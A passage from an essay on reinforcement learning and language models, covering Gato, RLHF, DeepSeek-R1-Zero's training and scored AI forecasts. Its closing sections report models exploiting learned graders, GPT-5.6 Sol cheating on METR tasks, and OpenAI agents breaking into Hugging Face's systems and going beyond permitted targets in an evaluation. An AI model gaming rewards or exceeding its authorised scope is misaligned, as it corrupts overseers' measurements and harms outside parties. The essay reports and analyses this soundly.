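| Atari *Boxing* | No. A network starting from random parameters seemed to do better. |

The best result came from the real robot. Gato's original stacking data only showed a red block being put on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. The benefit is large, but the two tasks are very similar.

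Reed and colleagues hypothesised that scaling up this approach could eventually cover any task, behaviour or body of interest. Their evidence for scaling was weak support for such a broad claim. The largest of three models did best, but the tests were mostly on tasks that all three had trained on. A few months later, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review by researchers in the field, concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks.

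Gato also lacked the ability that had made GPT-3 useful, which was learning a new task from examples in its prompt. Its context window held only 1,024 tokens, too few for an informative demonstration, so the researchers had to fine-tune it on new tasks instead. It was also trained from scratch, on text and games together. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still describes Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks, but adds that researchers have begun to build on pretrained models because training from scratch takes so much computing power. The agent in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), for example, starts from a language model that also accepts images. In new simulated scenes, it picked up objects 83% of the time, better than an RL policy that had access to the simulator's exact state.

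Work on robots and Minecraft moved in the same direction in 2022, with SayCan, RT-1 and Video PreTraining. RL research also continued. AlphaTensor and the plasma controllers appeared that same year, and DreamerV3 in January 2023.

### RL as the last stage

GPT-3 could do many tasks, but it had trained only to continue text. If someone typed a question, a list of similar questions could be a perfectly good continuation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RL to turn it into InstructGPT, a model that tries to do what the user asks. The training had three steps:

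1. People wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and RL made high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, which had also trained OpenAI Five.

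The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. It learns to make

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

agree with people's choices. If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time.

Raters generally preferred the answers of a much smaller InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3, according to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023). The raters were judging whether the models answered the question, and training had made the smaller model use its knowledge to do that, though it probably had no more knowledge than GPT-3.

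RL was much easier here than in most of the earlier projects. The model could already write readable answers, so it did not have to find its first reward by chance. Each answer got a score immediately, so the credit did not have to be divided among thousands of moves. The reward came from people's judgements, as Irpan had hoped in 2018, so nobody had to write a formula for a good answer. But the reward model only predicts what people will like, and if training goes on too long, the language model can learn to exploit errors in those predictions, as the Salesforce program exploited flaws in ROUGE.

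### Was the missing part a prior?

Shunyu Yao, then at OpenAI, explains this history in his April 2025 essay *The Second Half* by dividing RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors. For a long time, he argues, researchers worked almost entirely on algorithms. OpenAI then turned to environments with Gym, Universe and World of Bits, hoping to make the whole digital world a training environment for agents. This led to successes such as Dota 2 and the robot hand, but agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another, and they were still far from being able to use a computer. After GPT-2 and GPT-3, Yao concludes, it became clear that the missing part was the prior, which researchers could get "in a way totally unrelated from RL".

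Yao's own early work does not support this well. In 2019 he built an agent on GPT-2 to play text adventure games. These games consist entirely of text, so a language model's knowledge should help there if it helps anywhere. Yet the agent needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not carry over to new games. Yao's slides for a talk, *Language Agents*, list the same two faults as typical of agents that learn by trial and error, so starting from a language model had not removed them.

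Yao argues that an agent also has to reason in words before it acts. A person in a dungeon might think that it is dangerous, that they need a weapon, and that there could be one in a locked chest. In classical RL, adding thoughts as possible actions looks like a terrible idea. If one of two boxes contains $1 million, choosing one at random is worth $500,000 on average, but adding endless empty boxes reduces that to nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because they are endless and do not change the world. Yao suggests that pretraining makes them useful, since a model trained on a lot of text is already somewhat able to pick thoughts that help it act. He admits that he can't fully explain why this works.

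This is plausible, but his example does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the later agents that generalised better also used much larger models. GPT-2's prior may simply have been too weak. A fairer test would be to run a large model on the same games with and without reasoning, using the same amount of RL.

Yao also exaggerates when he writes that "no one paid any attention to priors". AlphaStar and the first AlphaGo both began by imitating people, and Kurenkov had criticised learning from scratch in 2018. But those two systems got their priors from recordings of the game they were going to play, whereas a language model's prior helps with tasks nobody had in mind during pretraining.

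DreamerV3 is a better objection because it reached diamonds in Minecraft without the human play that Video PreTraining had relied on. AlphaGo Zero had similarly done better without the human games that helped the first AlphaGo, so priors may be a temporary aid. But in both cases the later system could practise in the simulator it would be tested in, and DreamerV3 still needed a new network for each task. DreamerV3 therefore counts against the idea that hard exploration always requires a prior, but not against Yao's stronger point that agents need one to handle tasks they haven't trained on.

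The prior may also have been available for some time before researchers made full use of it. Interconnects' *An unexpected RL renaissance* notes that RL with verifiable rewards, which can come from automatic checks such as whether an answer is correct, also works on older language models, and asks why the field overlooked it.

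## How do the dated forecasts score?

In his emails of June and July 2017, Ilya Sutskever made nine dated, unconditional forecasts. OpenAI met the second of his two forecasts about one-on-one Dota 2 on time. Seven others failed, and the one about chatbots is too vague to judge. Rodney Brooks, who published cautious predictions in January 2018, did much better on robots but did not foresee language models.

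Both tables below show the outcome of each forecast on its due date, judged by the forecast's plain wording. If a forecast came true later, they also give the date and method.

| Forecast | Author | Made | Due | Outcome by then | When and how it came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win one-on-one Dota 2 | Sutskever | 12 June 2017 | July 2017 | Missed | 11 August 2017, through self-play, by OpenAI's own account |
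| Beat all humans at one-on-one Dota 2 | Sutskever | 20 July 2017 | August 2017 | Met, by the same account | On time |
| "Completely solve" adversarial examples | Sutskever | 12 July 2017 | End of August 2017 | Missed | Not yet |
| Physical robot hand solves a Rubik's cube | Sutskever | 20 July 2017 | September 2017 | Missed | Partly in October 2019, through RL in simulation (2 of 10 full scrambles in OpenAI's own tests) |
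| Robot hand does at least one of three tricks | Sutskever | 12 June 2017 | December 2017 | Missed | Partly, with the same cube result |
| Robotics "completely solved" | Sutskever | 12 July 2017 | July 2020 | Missed | Not yet |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | Sutskever | 12 July 2017 | July 2020 | Missed, on the likely meaning | By August 2026, through language models |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | Sutskever | 12 July 2017 | July 2020 | Missed | Arguably September 2025, through language models (OpenAI's own report) |
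| Convincing chatbots | Sutskever | 12 July 2017 | July 2020 | Unclear | Late 2022 at the latest, through language models |
| A chance of AGI, given faster hardware and the right algorithm | Sutskever | 12 July 2017 | About 2023–2025 | Neither a hit nor a miss | Not applicable |
| Robot hand does all three tricks | Altman | 17 December 2018 | March 2019 | Missed | Not yet |
| AGI "can really happen" | Brockman | 31 January 2018 | January 2028 | Not yet due | Open |

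On 12 July, when the first Dota deadline passed, Sutskever reported that the bot had beaten OpenAI's best tester, who was among the top 30 one-on-one players in North America. People could still beat it by playing strangely. Eight days later he wrote that this no longer worked and that the bot was on track to beat everyone within a month, according to an email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He therefore set his second deadline when the project was nearly finished.

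In the same email he reported that the robot hand could now solve a Rubik's cube in simulation and promised that the physical robot would do it in September. He had allowed about two months for the move from simulator to robot, but it took more than two years. Dota needed no such step because the bot trained in the game it was going to play.

He also announced that OpenAI had released an adversarial example that fooled a camera from all angles at once. So his colleagues were evidently getting better at the attack when he promised a complete defence, which researchers still don't have.

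The nine forecasts are a small sample and are not independent, since four come from one sentence, two are about the same bot and two are about the same robot hand. The emails also became public only after the outcomes were known, while most other researchers' guesses from 2017 remain private. The misses are therefore good evidence about how well Sutskever judged dates that summer, but weak evidence about AI forecasters in general.

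### The forecasts that came true late

In July 2020 OpenAI had only just introduced GPT-3, and whether it was already a convincing chatbot depends on who was judging. After ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, little doubt remained that convincing chatbots existed.

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that its system had solved all twelve problems within the five hours allowed at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university programming teams. The best human team solved eleven. The system used general-purpose reasoning models, which are language models with further RL training. The result depends on OpenAI's own account of how the system worked, and one contest is not enough to establish "consistently".

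The theorem forecast is harder to score. In 1996 a program that did no learning proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s, so on a loose reading the forecast had come true before Sutskever made it. He presumably meant a system that learns. On that reading, the best evidence comes from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model resolved one of them, the unit distance conjecture. The proof was 18 pages long, and a later project needed 1.2 million lines to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

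Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, also built a test from 68 unsolved Erdős problems (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each model got one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000. Epoch AI concluded that such breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon".

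They soon became more common. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had been solved, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Sutskever's forecast required only one theorem, so it has clearly come true, though about six years late.

None of these late successes came from self-play in a competitive simulation. Sutskever had not named a method for achieving them, so this counts more against his general emphasis on self-play than against his forecasts. He had also predicted that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough computing power, and that prediction now looks more accurate than any of his dates.

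His AGI forecast can't be scored as right or wrong, because "an actual chance" could mean 5% or 50%. He was more confident that the algorithm would come from a competitive multi-agent simulation. By 2025 nobody had found it that way, and the most general systems had come from training models to predict text.

### Scoring the cautious side

The same test should apply to Brooks's predictions and to those of the wider field. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, over a year before AlphaGo Zero. For each task, they calculated the year by which the researchers as a group gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people.

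Brooks mostly used two kinds of date. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, and "BY 2027" means by 2027 at the latest.

| Forecast | Author | Made | Due | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical press reports on the limits of deep learning and of RL in games | Brooks | January 2018 | BY 2018 | Met |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Brooks | January 2018 | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Brooks counts language models, but they are deep learning |
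| Conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious patterns | Brooks | January 2018 | Lab NET 2023, in use 2025 | Half met, through language models |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up point in part of a major US city | Brooks | January 2018 | NET 2032 | Apparently happened years earlier, though Brooks disputes it |
| Robot carries parcels from a van into a house | Brooks | January 2018 | Lab NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Brooks knows of no convincing demonstration |
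| Robot gets around almost any US home | Brooks | January 2018 | Lab NET 2026, on sale NET 2030 | Brooks knows of no demonstration |
| Robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Brooks | January 2018 | NET 2028 | Brooks knows of no reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Brooks | January 2018 | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| Translating languages | Survey | Mid-2016 | 2024 | Unclear, since there is no agreed test |
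| Writing high-school essays | Survey | Mid-2016 | 2026 | Probably met early, through language models |
| Driving a truck | Survey | Mid-2016 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Working in retail | Survey | Mid-2016 | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Working as a surgeon | Survey | Mid-2016 | 2053 | Not yet due |

Brooks has published a scorecard every January. In the eighth, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic.

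If nothing happens by the forecast date, a "no earlier than" (NET) forecast is correct and a promise like Sutskever's is wrong. Most of Brooks's robot dates are NET, so slow progress was bound to favour him. His forecasts were still worth making, because Sutskever expected robotics to be solved by 2020. Brooks set a high standard for a house robot, which must handle steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He dismisses videos of dancing humanoids as "theater" because RL has optimised their movements for the exact floors and walls shown.

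In the summer of 2026, Brooks scored two of his robot predictions about 18 months early. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) argued that parcel delivery into houses and physical care for the elderly had made no real visible progress in more than eight years, so neither would be in use before 2028. He will probably be right, though he could easily have waited. He also thinks his dates for selling a house robot, 2030 and 2035, may be too early.

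The table omits his largest miss because it had no exact date. In 2018 he wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things, and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He was right about robots, but less than three years later GPT-3 could attempt almost any short written task.

Brooks also scores himself generously on the "next big thing". He admits that he had no idea it would be language models, but takes credit for the date and for saying that someone had already published the key work. In 2018, a commenter whom he addressed as Yann had objected that deep learning would not go away, just as heat engines outlasted steam engines. Brooks answered that he meant the hype would move to something new. He deserves some credit on that reading, but language models are deep neural networks, so the commenter's point has held up better than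 Brooks's original wording.

The taxi forecast is a clearer failure. Brooks wrote that no driverless service would let passengers choose their own pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo, Google's sister company, already runs services that he describes as feeling like Uber or Lyft. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, because people still help Waymo's cars remotely. The help matters, since few people would have accepted that OpenAI's robot hand met Sutskever's forecast if it had needed occasional remote help with the cube. But Brooks didn't mention remote help in his forecast.

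He scored his prediction about conversation more strictly. In January 2024 he counted it as half a success, because ChatGPT did not fall into obvious patterns but it remembered only the current conversation. Two years later he called the prediction too optimistic and said that language models still needed something like a memory of past events. This is a demanding reading of "long term context", and a chatbot that saved notes about earlier conversations might satisfy a looser reading.

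The survey is harder to score, because a 50% date should turn out too early about half the time. Its respondents expected 20 of 32 narrow milestones within ten years, which was not especially cautious. But their answers about AI in general depended heavily on the question. Grace and colleagues asked most of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their 50% date was 45 years away. Others got a logically similar question about automating every job, and their 50% date was 122 years away. Because these answers differ so much, neither figure should carry much weight.

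On the question about tasks, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2025, so the chance Sutskever gave to AGI by about the same year was less unusual than it looks. He differed from the field much more in expecting robotics to be finished by 2020.

### Errors of timing, method and order

Sutskever's timing errors varied with the kind of task. He was off by a month on Dota, about two years on the cube, and five or six years on programming contests and theorems. His robotics forecast is already more than six years overdue. Brooks predicted home robots too early and, apparently, taxis too late.

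Both men also failed to predict which method would produce the most general systems. Sutskever backed self-play, although he was unusually hopeful about larger language models in 2018. Brooks's forecasts held up better because he backed no particular method.

Conversation came well before robotics, and the forecasts that had the order wrong were mostly OpenAI's. In July 2017, Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" by the time chatbots were merely convincing. In a December 2018 email, Sam Altman also put robotics first, expecting the robot-hand tricks nine months before a good dialogue bot.

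Brooks correctly predicted that AI would handle conversation before dexterous physical work. He expected the conversational agent he described to be in use by 2025 and dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030. The survey's respondents also expected AI to translate and write essays before it could drive trucks, work in retail or perform surgery, although they didn't expect it to write a bestselling book until 2049. People could therefore have guessed in 2016 that language tasks would come before most physical work, without knowing how language models would develop.

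### What Irpan and Yudkowsky changed their minds about

Alex Irpan was right in 2018 about what deep RL could not yet do, but he has since moved his AGI forecast earlier twice. In 2015 he gave AGI a 10% chance by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. In 2020 he changed these to 10% by 2035 and 50% by 2045. Best of AI's *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up (Again)* (2024), a summary of his later post, gives the latest figures as 10% by 2028, 25% by 2035 and still 50% by 2045. Between 2015 and 2024 his 10% date moved 17 years earlier and his 50% date only five, so he mainly raised his estimate of the chance that AGI arrives early.

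His main reason was scaling. Irpan (2024) recalls that by 2020 he thought about 65% of AI progress came from computing power and 35% from algorithms, and suspected that many human-like ways of learning might appear in larger models. He thought the case for scaling deserved attention but was not settled. A forecaster could therefore be right that RL from scratch would disappoint and still predict too late a date for AGI, because another method was improving quickly.

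Eliezer Yudkowsky revised his side of the argument with Robin Hanson in 2021. He had expected fast progress to need an AI that improves itself, but he wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a network could be and still generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He took this as a sign that he had not gone far enough in disagreeing with Hanson.

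That is a fair account of the architecture, since GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2. But he conceded that the world might now spend some time with AI at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any sudden jump. This concession brings him closer to Hanson on the pace of change, and it has fitted the years since well. Their argument can't be scored as Sutskever's emails can, because it and its predictions have no dates.

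## Does the record count against today's version of the argument?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, is also one of the main advocates of the argument that replaced the one for self-play. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, who helped found RL as a field, predict that AI systems will soon learn mostly from their own interactions with the world instead of from human writing, and will become superhuman that way. They acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap between simulation" and reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are hard to define. Researchers then largely dropped RL in favour of language models, which could do far more things.

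As premises and a conclusion, the present argument is:

1. Pretraining gives a language model the prior that earlier RL agents lacked, so it can make a reasonable attempt at almost any written task.
2. A computer can check the results of many tasks, such as a numerical answer or a piece of software. These verifiable rewards do the job that winning does in Go.
3. In Go, RL with a reliable reward carried a program past every human player.
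4. Therefore, more RL will soon carry language models past human level in many fields.

Silver and Sutton credit human text with giving language models a "sweeping level of generality". But they argue that imitation alone probably can't make a system superhuman in many important fields, partly because existing text doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

Besides checkable answers, they propose rewarding agents for measured consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. An expert who rates a plan before anyone has tried it can only reward ideas the expert already appreciates. They argue that "incredible new capabilities will arise once the full potential of experiential learning is harnessed". They call the transition imminent but give no date, so nobody can score their prediction as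 strictly as Sutskever's.

The weakest step in the argument is generalizing from Go to many other fields. Go has a perfect simulator, and each game has an undisputed winner. The conclusion depends on how many other fields have something close enough to both.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of the method in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a language model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They then trained it by RL on mathematics, programming and logic questions, without giving it any human-written solutions to imitate at this stage. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step works like this:

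1. The program picks 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each, setting out its reasoning before the final answer.
2. A fixed rule scores every answer. It compares a mathematical result with the known one, or runs a program against a set of tests. The model also earns some reward for using the required format.
3. The program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

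$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ become less likely, while limiting how far the model can move in one update.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program doesn't need a second network to estimate values, because it compares each answer with the other 15.

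After 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on AIME 2024, a contest for strong American high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question 16 times and gave the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

Guo and colleagues call this "pure reinforcement learning", but AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, while their model had already been pretrained on text containing a great deal of mathematics and code. That text included some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this exposure allows the model to produce plausible solutions, so that RL can reinforce the good ones.

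### Does RL add abilities or make old ones reliable?

Before 2022, an agent starting from random play might never get its first reward. DeepSeek's model was much more likely to get one. On a question it gets right 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one right answer about 93% of the time.

The problem returns with harder questions. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are the questions a model would have to learn from to go beyond its present abilities.

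Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RL goes beyond them. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.02$, the chance of solving the problem at least once is 2% in one attempt and 99.4% in 256. A model can therefore be able to solve a problem even if it usually fails when given one attempt.

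RL-trained models did better than the base models they were trained from when both had one attempt at each problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised one-attempt accuracy on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts. The model had become more reliable on some problems, but it now rarely or never solved others that it could solve before RL.

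Lucky guesses don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems it had rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw a similar pattern in programming, where guessing is almost useless because the program has to pass a set of tests.

More recent results on short RL runs mostly support them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But when the researchers continued a different training run for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

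Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had already made the stronger claim that running RL for many more steps than usual, with a method called ProRL, let models solve problems beyond the base model's reach. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and performance sometimes got worse. The company proposes sampling more answers to each question. This should help with exploration, because a problem that the model solves once in 500 attempts will usually yield no correct answers in a group of 16.

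Cai and colleagues found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a few worked solutions from a teacher model, and then applied RL. They repeated this for three rounds, choosing 20 problems for the teacher in each. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points with this method and fell by 0.5 with ordinary RL. The result is encouraging, but the new ideas came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had also found that imitating a stronger model expands what a model can solve.

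Whether RL gives a model new abilities depends partly on how "new" is defined. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes a model more reliable at simple steps until it can combine them into long solutions that it did not produce before. Suppose a problem requires 16 steps and the model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 65,000 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds 44% of the time, even though none of the steps is new to it.

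*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarises experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining in this way, and says it remains unclear how far they can learn entirely new ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RL training and a clear one by the end. Such changes are weaker evidence than a newly solved problem, since a model may reach the same answers through different internal processes.

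Yue and colleagues seem right about the kind of RL they tested. Their result matters more for the comparison with Go than for usefulness, because someone who asks a question usually wants one good answer and can't pick it out of 256. A player that moves at random would almost never produce a game like AlphaGo Zero's, even in billions of attempts, so self-play clearly took AlphaGo Zero far beyond its starting point. The published experiments on language models don't show anything comparable. But they used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs, or practice over many turns in an environment, would change the result.

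### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

RL on checkable tasks improves other abilities unevenly. When DeepSeek gave an intermediate version of its R1 model a round of RL on reasoning tasks, its AIME score rose from 59% to 74%. On two tests where a judge compares general-purpose answers, one score rose from 50.1% to 55.8% and the other fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. Both scores rose sharply later, when DeepSeek also trained the model on general tasks.

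*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer by asking language models to write very simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the full rules and worked examples in the prompts. In a language with only eight commands, OpenAI's o1, which had extensive RL training, printed a two-letter word correctly in 64–71% of cases. No other model got above 13%. But o1 sorted a list of five items correctly only 1% of the time. In the second language, it had no clear advantage at printing, and every model failed at calculating factorials.

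Those models are old by 2026 standards. A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, places an agent in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

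Many reports instead gave Astra's score as 99.9%, next to 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what information the model keeps from one move to the next.

| Model | Harness | Reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-3 score |
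|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Not specified | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Maximum | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% |

In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The harness mattered so much that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The fair comparison between the two models is 7.8% with 62.7%.

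But OpenAI has a reasonable complaint about the Standard harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, it reported that Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. Nobody would choose to run an agent that loses its reasoning after every move, so the adapter may be the better guide to what Astra can do in practice.

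Astra's result on either harness is strong evidence against the claim that these systems can only repeat tasks they have practised. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote a game's rules as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track them. Earlier Atari agents usually needed hours or days of practice on a game to play it well.

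It is harder to say how much of this is due to RL, because OpenAI credits Astra to years of combined work on pretraining, RL and alignment, and a benchmark score can't separate their effects. ARC-AGI-3 also consists of games, with exact simulators and goals that a computer can check. Astra has shown that it can handle new games of this kind, which earlier RL agents could not do, but this covers only part of the gap that Silver and Sutton describe between closed problems and open-ended ones.

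### How much does a checked answer teach?

Andrej Karpathy complained years ago that each reward in RL carries very little information. He has since repeated the complaint about language models, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has made a similar case. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning and then be trained only on whether the final answer was right. If it was, RL strengthens every step that led to it, including any mistakes.

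DeepSeek's training run used 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. If each result carries at most one bit, the run received at most 0.67 megabytes of information about which answers were right. That is close to the limit for the results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games. By comparison, pretraining had used nearly three million tokens of text for each answer in DeepSeek's run.

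Yet the model's contest score rose fivefold, probably because the model already had many ways of approaching a problem and needed little information to choose among them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from a list of a million, but only if that item is on the list. Karpathy and Ord's objection is therefore stronger where RL must teach something the model didn't learn in pretraining. DeepSeek's method also has no equivalent of the search that AlphaGo Zero learned most from.

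The objection also gets stronger as tasks get longer. An agent gets one result from an eight-hour task in the time it would take to get 480 from one-minute tasks. DeepSeek ran into this problem in 2025. Guo and colleagues write that they had not used large-scale RL much for software engineering because checking the results took too long, and that R1 was therefore not much better at it than the company's earlier model. Running more copies at once helps but costs more. Giving credit for partial progress would also help, but it brings back the difficulties of reward shaping.

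### Rewards that a model can cheat

Guo and colleagues chose a reward rule that checks the final answer because such a rule is harder to exploit than most rewards. Learned graders can score writing and other open-ended work, but Guo and colleagues noticed that models increasingly exploit these graders as RL continues.

Models can cheat on automatic checks too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was longer when it counted runs in which the model had cheated as successes rather than failures, and METR did not regard its figures as robust. Cheating affects the argument both because it can spoil the reward during training and because it makes the progress that people cite as evidence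 harder to measure.

An agent may also reach its goal by means that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. Sol went beyond them in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. If that improvement extends to other settings, the problem may be more manageable than the old examples suggested. But OpenAI designed the evaluation after a known incident, so a score of zero is weaker evidence than the same score on an outside test with unfamiliar tasks.

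Silver and Sutton propose to solve the reward problem by combining measurements from the world according to what the user wants, and correcting the combination when the user is dissatisfied. If a user asked to get fitter, the system might turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. This is more flexible than a fixed formula. But an agent rewarded for lowering the user's resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, and the user might not object until much later.

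Measured consequences also arrive slowly. If each trial of a fitness plan takes three months, a company with a million users would need about 16 months to collect as many results as DeepSeek got from its 5.3 million answers. Many things besides the plan affect a person's heart rate in those months, so each result would be much less informative than a passed software test. The same shortage of experience held back robotics, though an assistant with many millions of users could reduce it considerably.

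### Who supplies the tasks?

Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero an endless supply of Go practice at the right difficulty. Most language-model training still needs someone to provide the questions. Judging by the length of its training run, DeepSeek used about 208,000 questions, each with an answer or test that a program could check. A company that wants to train agents for office work must build a copy of the software office workers use, write tasks for it and find a way to score the agents' attempts.

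Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey attempts to hand this work over to the models. They describe five levels of independence, ranging from people judging individual answers to what they call an idealised loop, in which the model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together without continued human design.

The closest thing to self-play is *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 project by Andrew Zhao and colleagues. One language model invents short programming problems and solves them, while a code interpreter checks the answers. The model earns reward for inventing problems it can solve only some of the time, so the difficulty rises as it improves. Zhao and colleagues reported better overall results in programming and mathematics than those of similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

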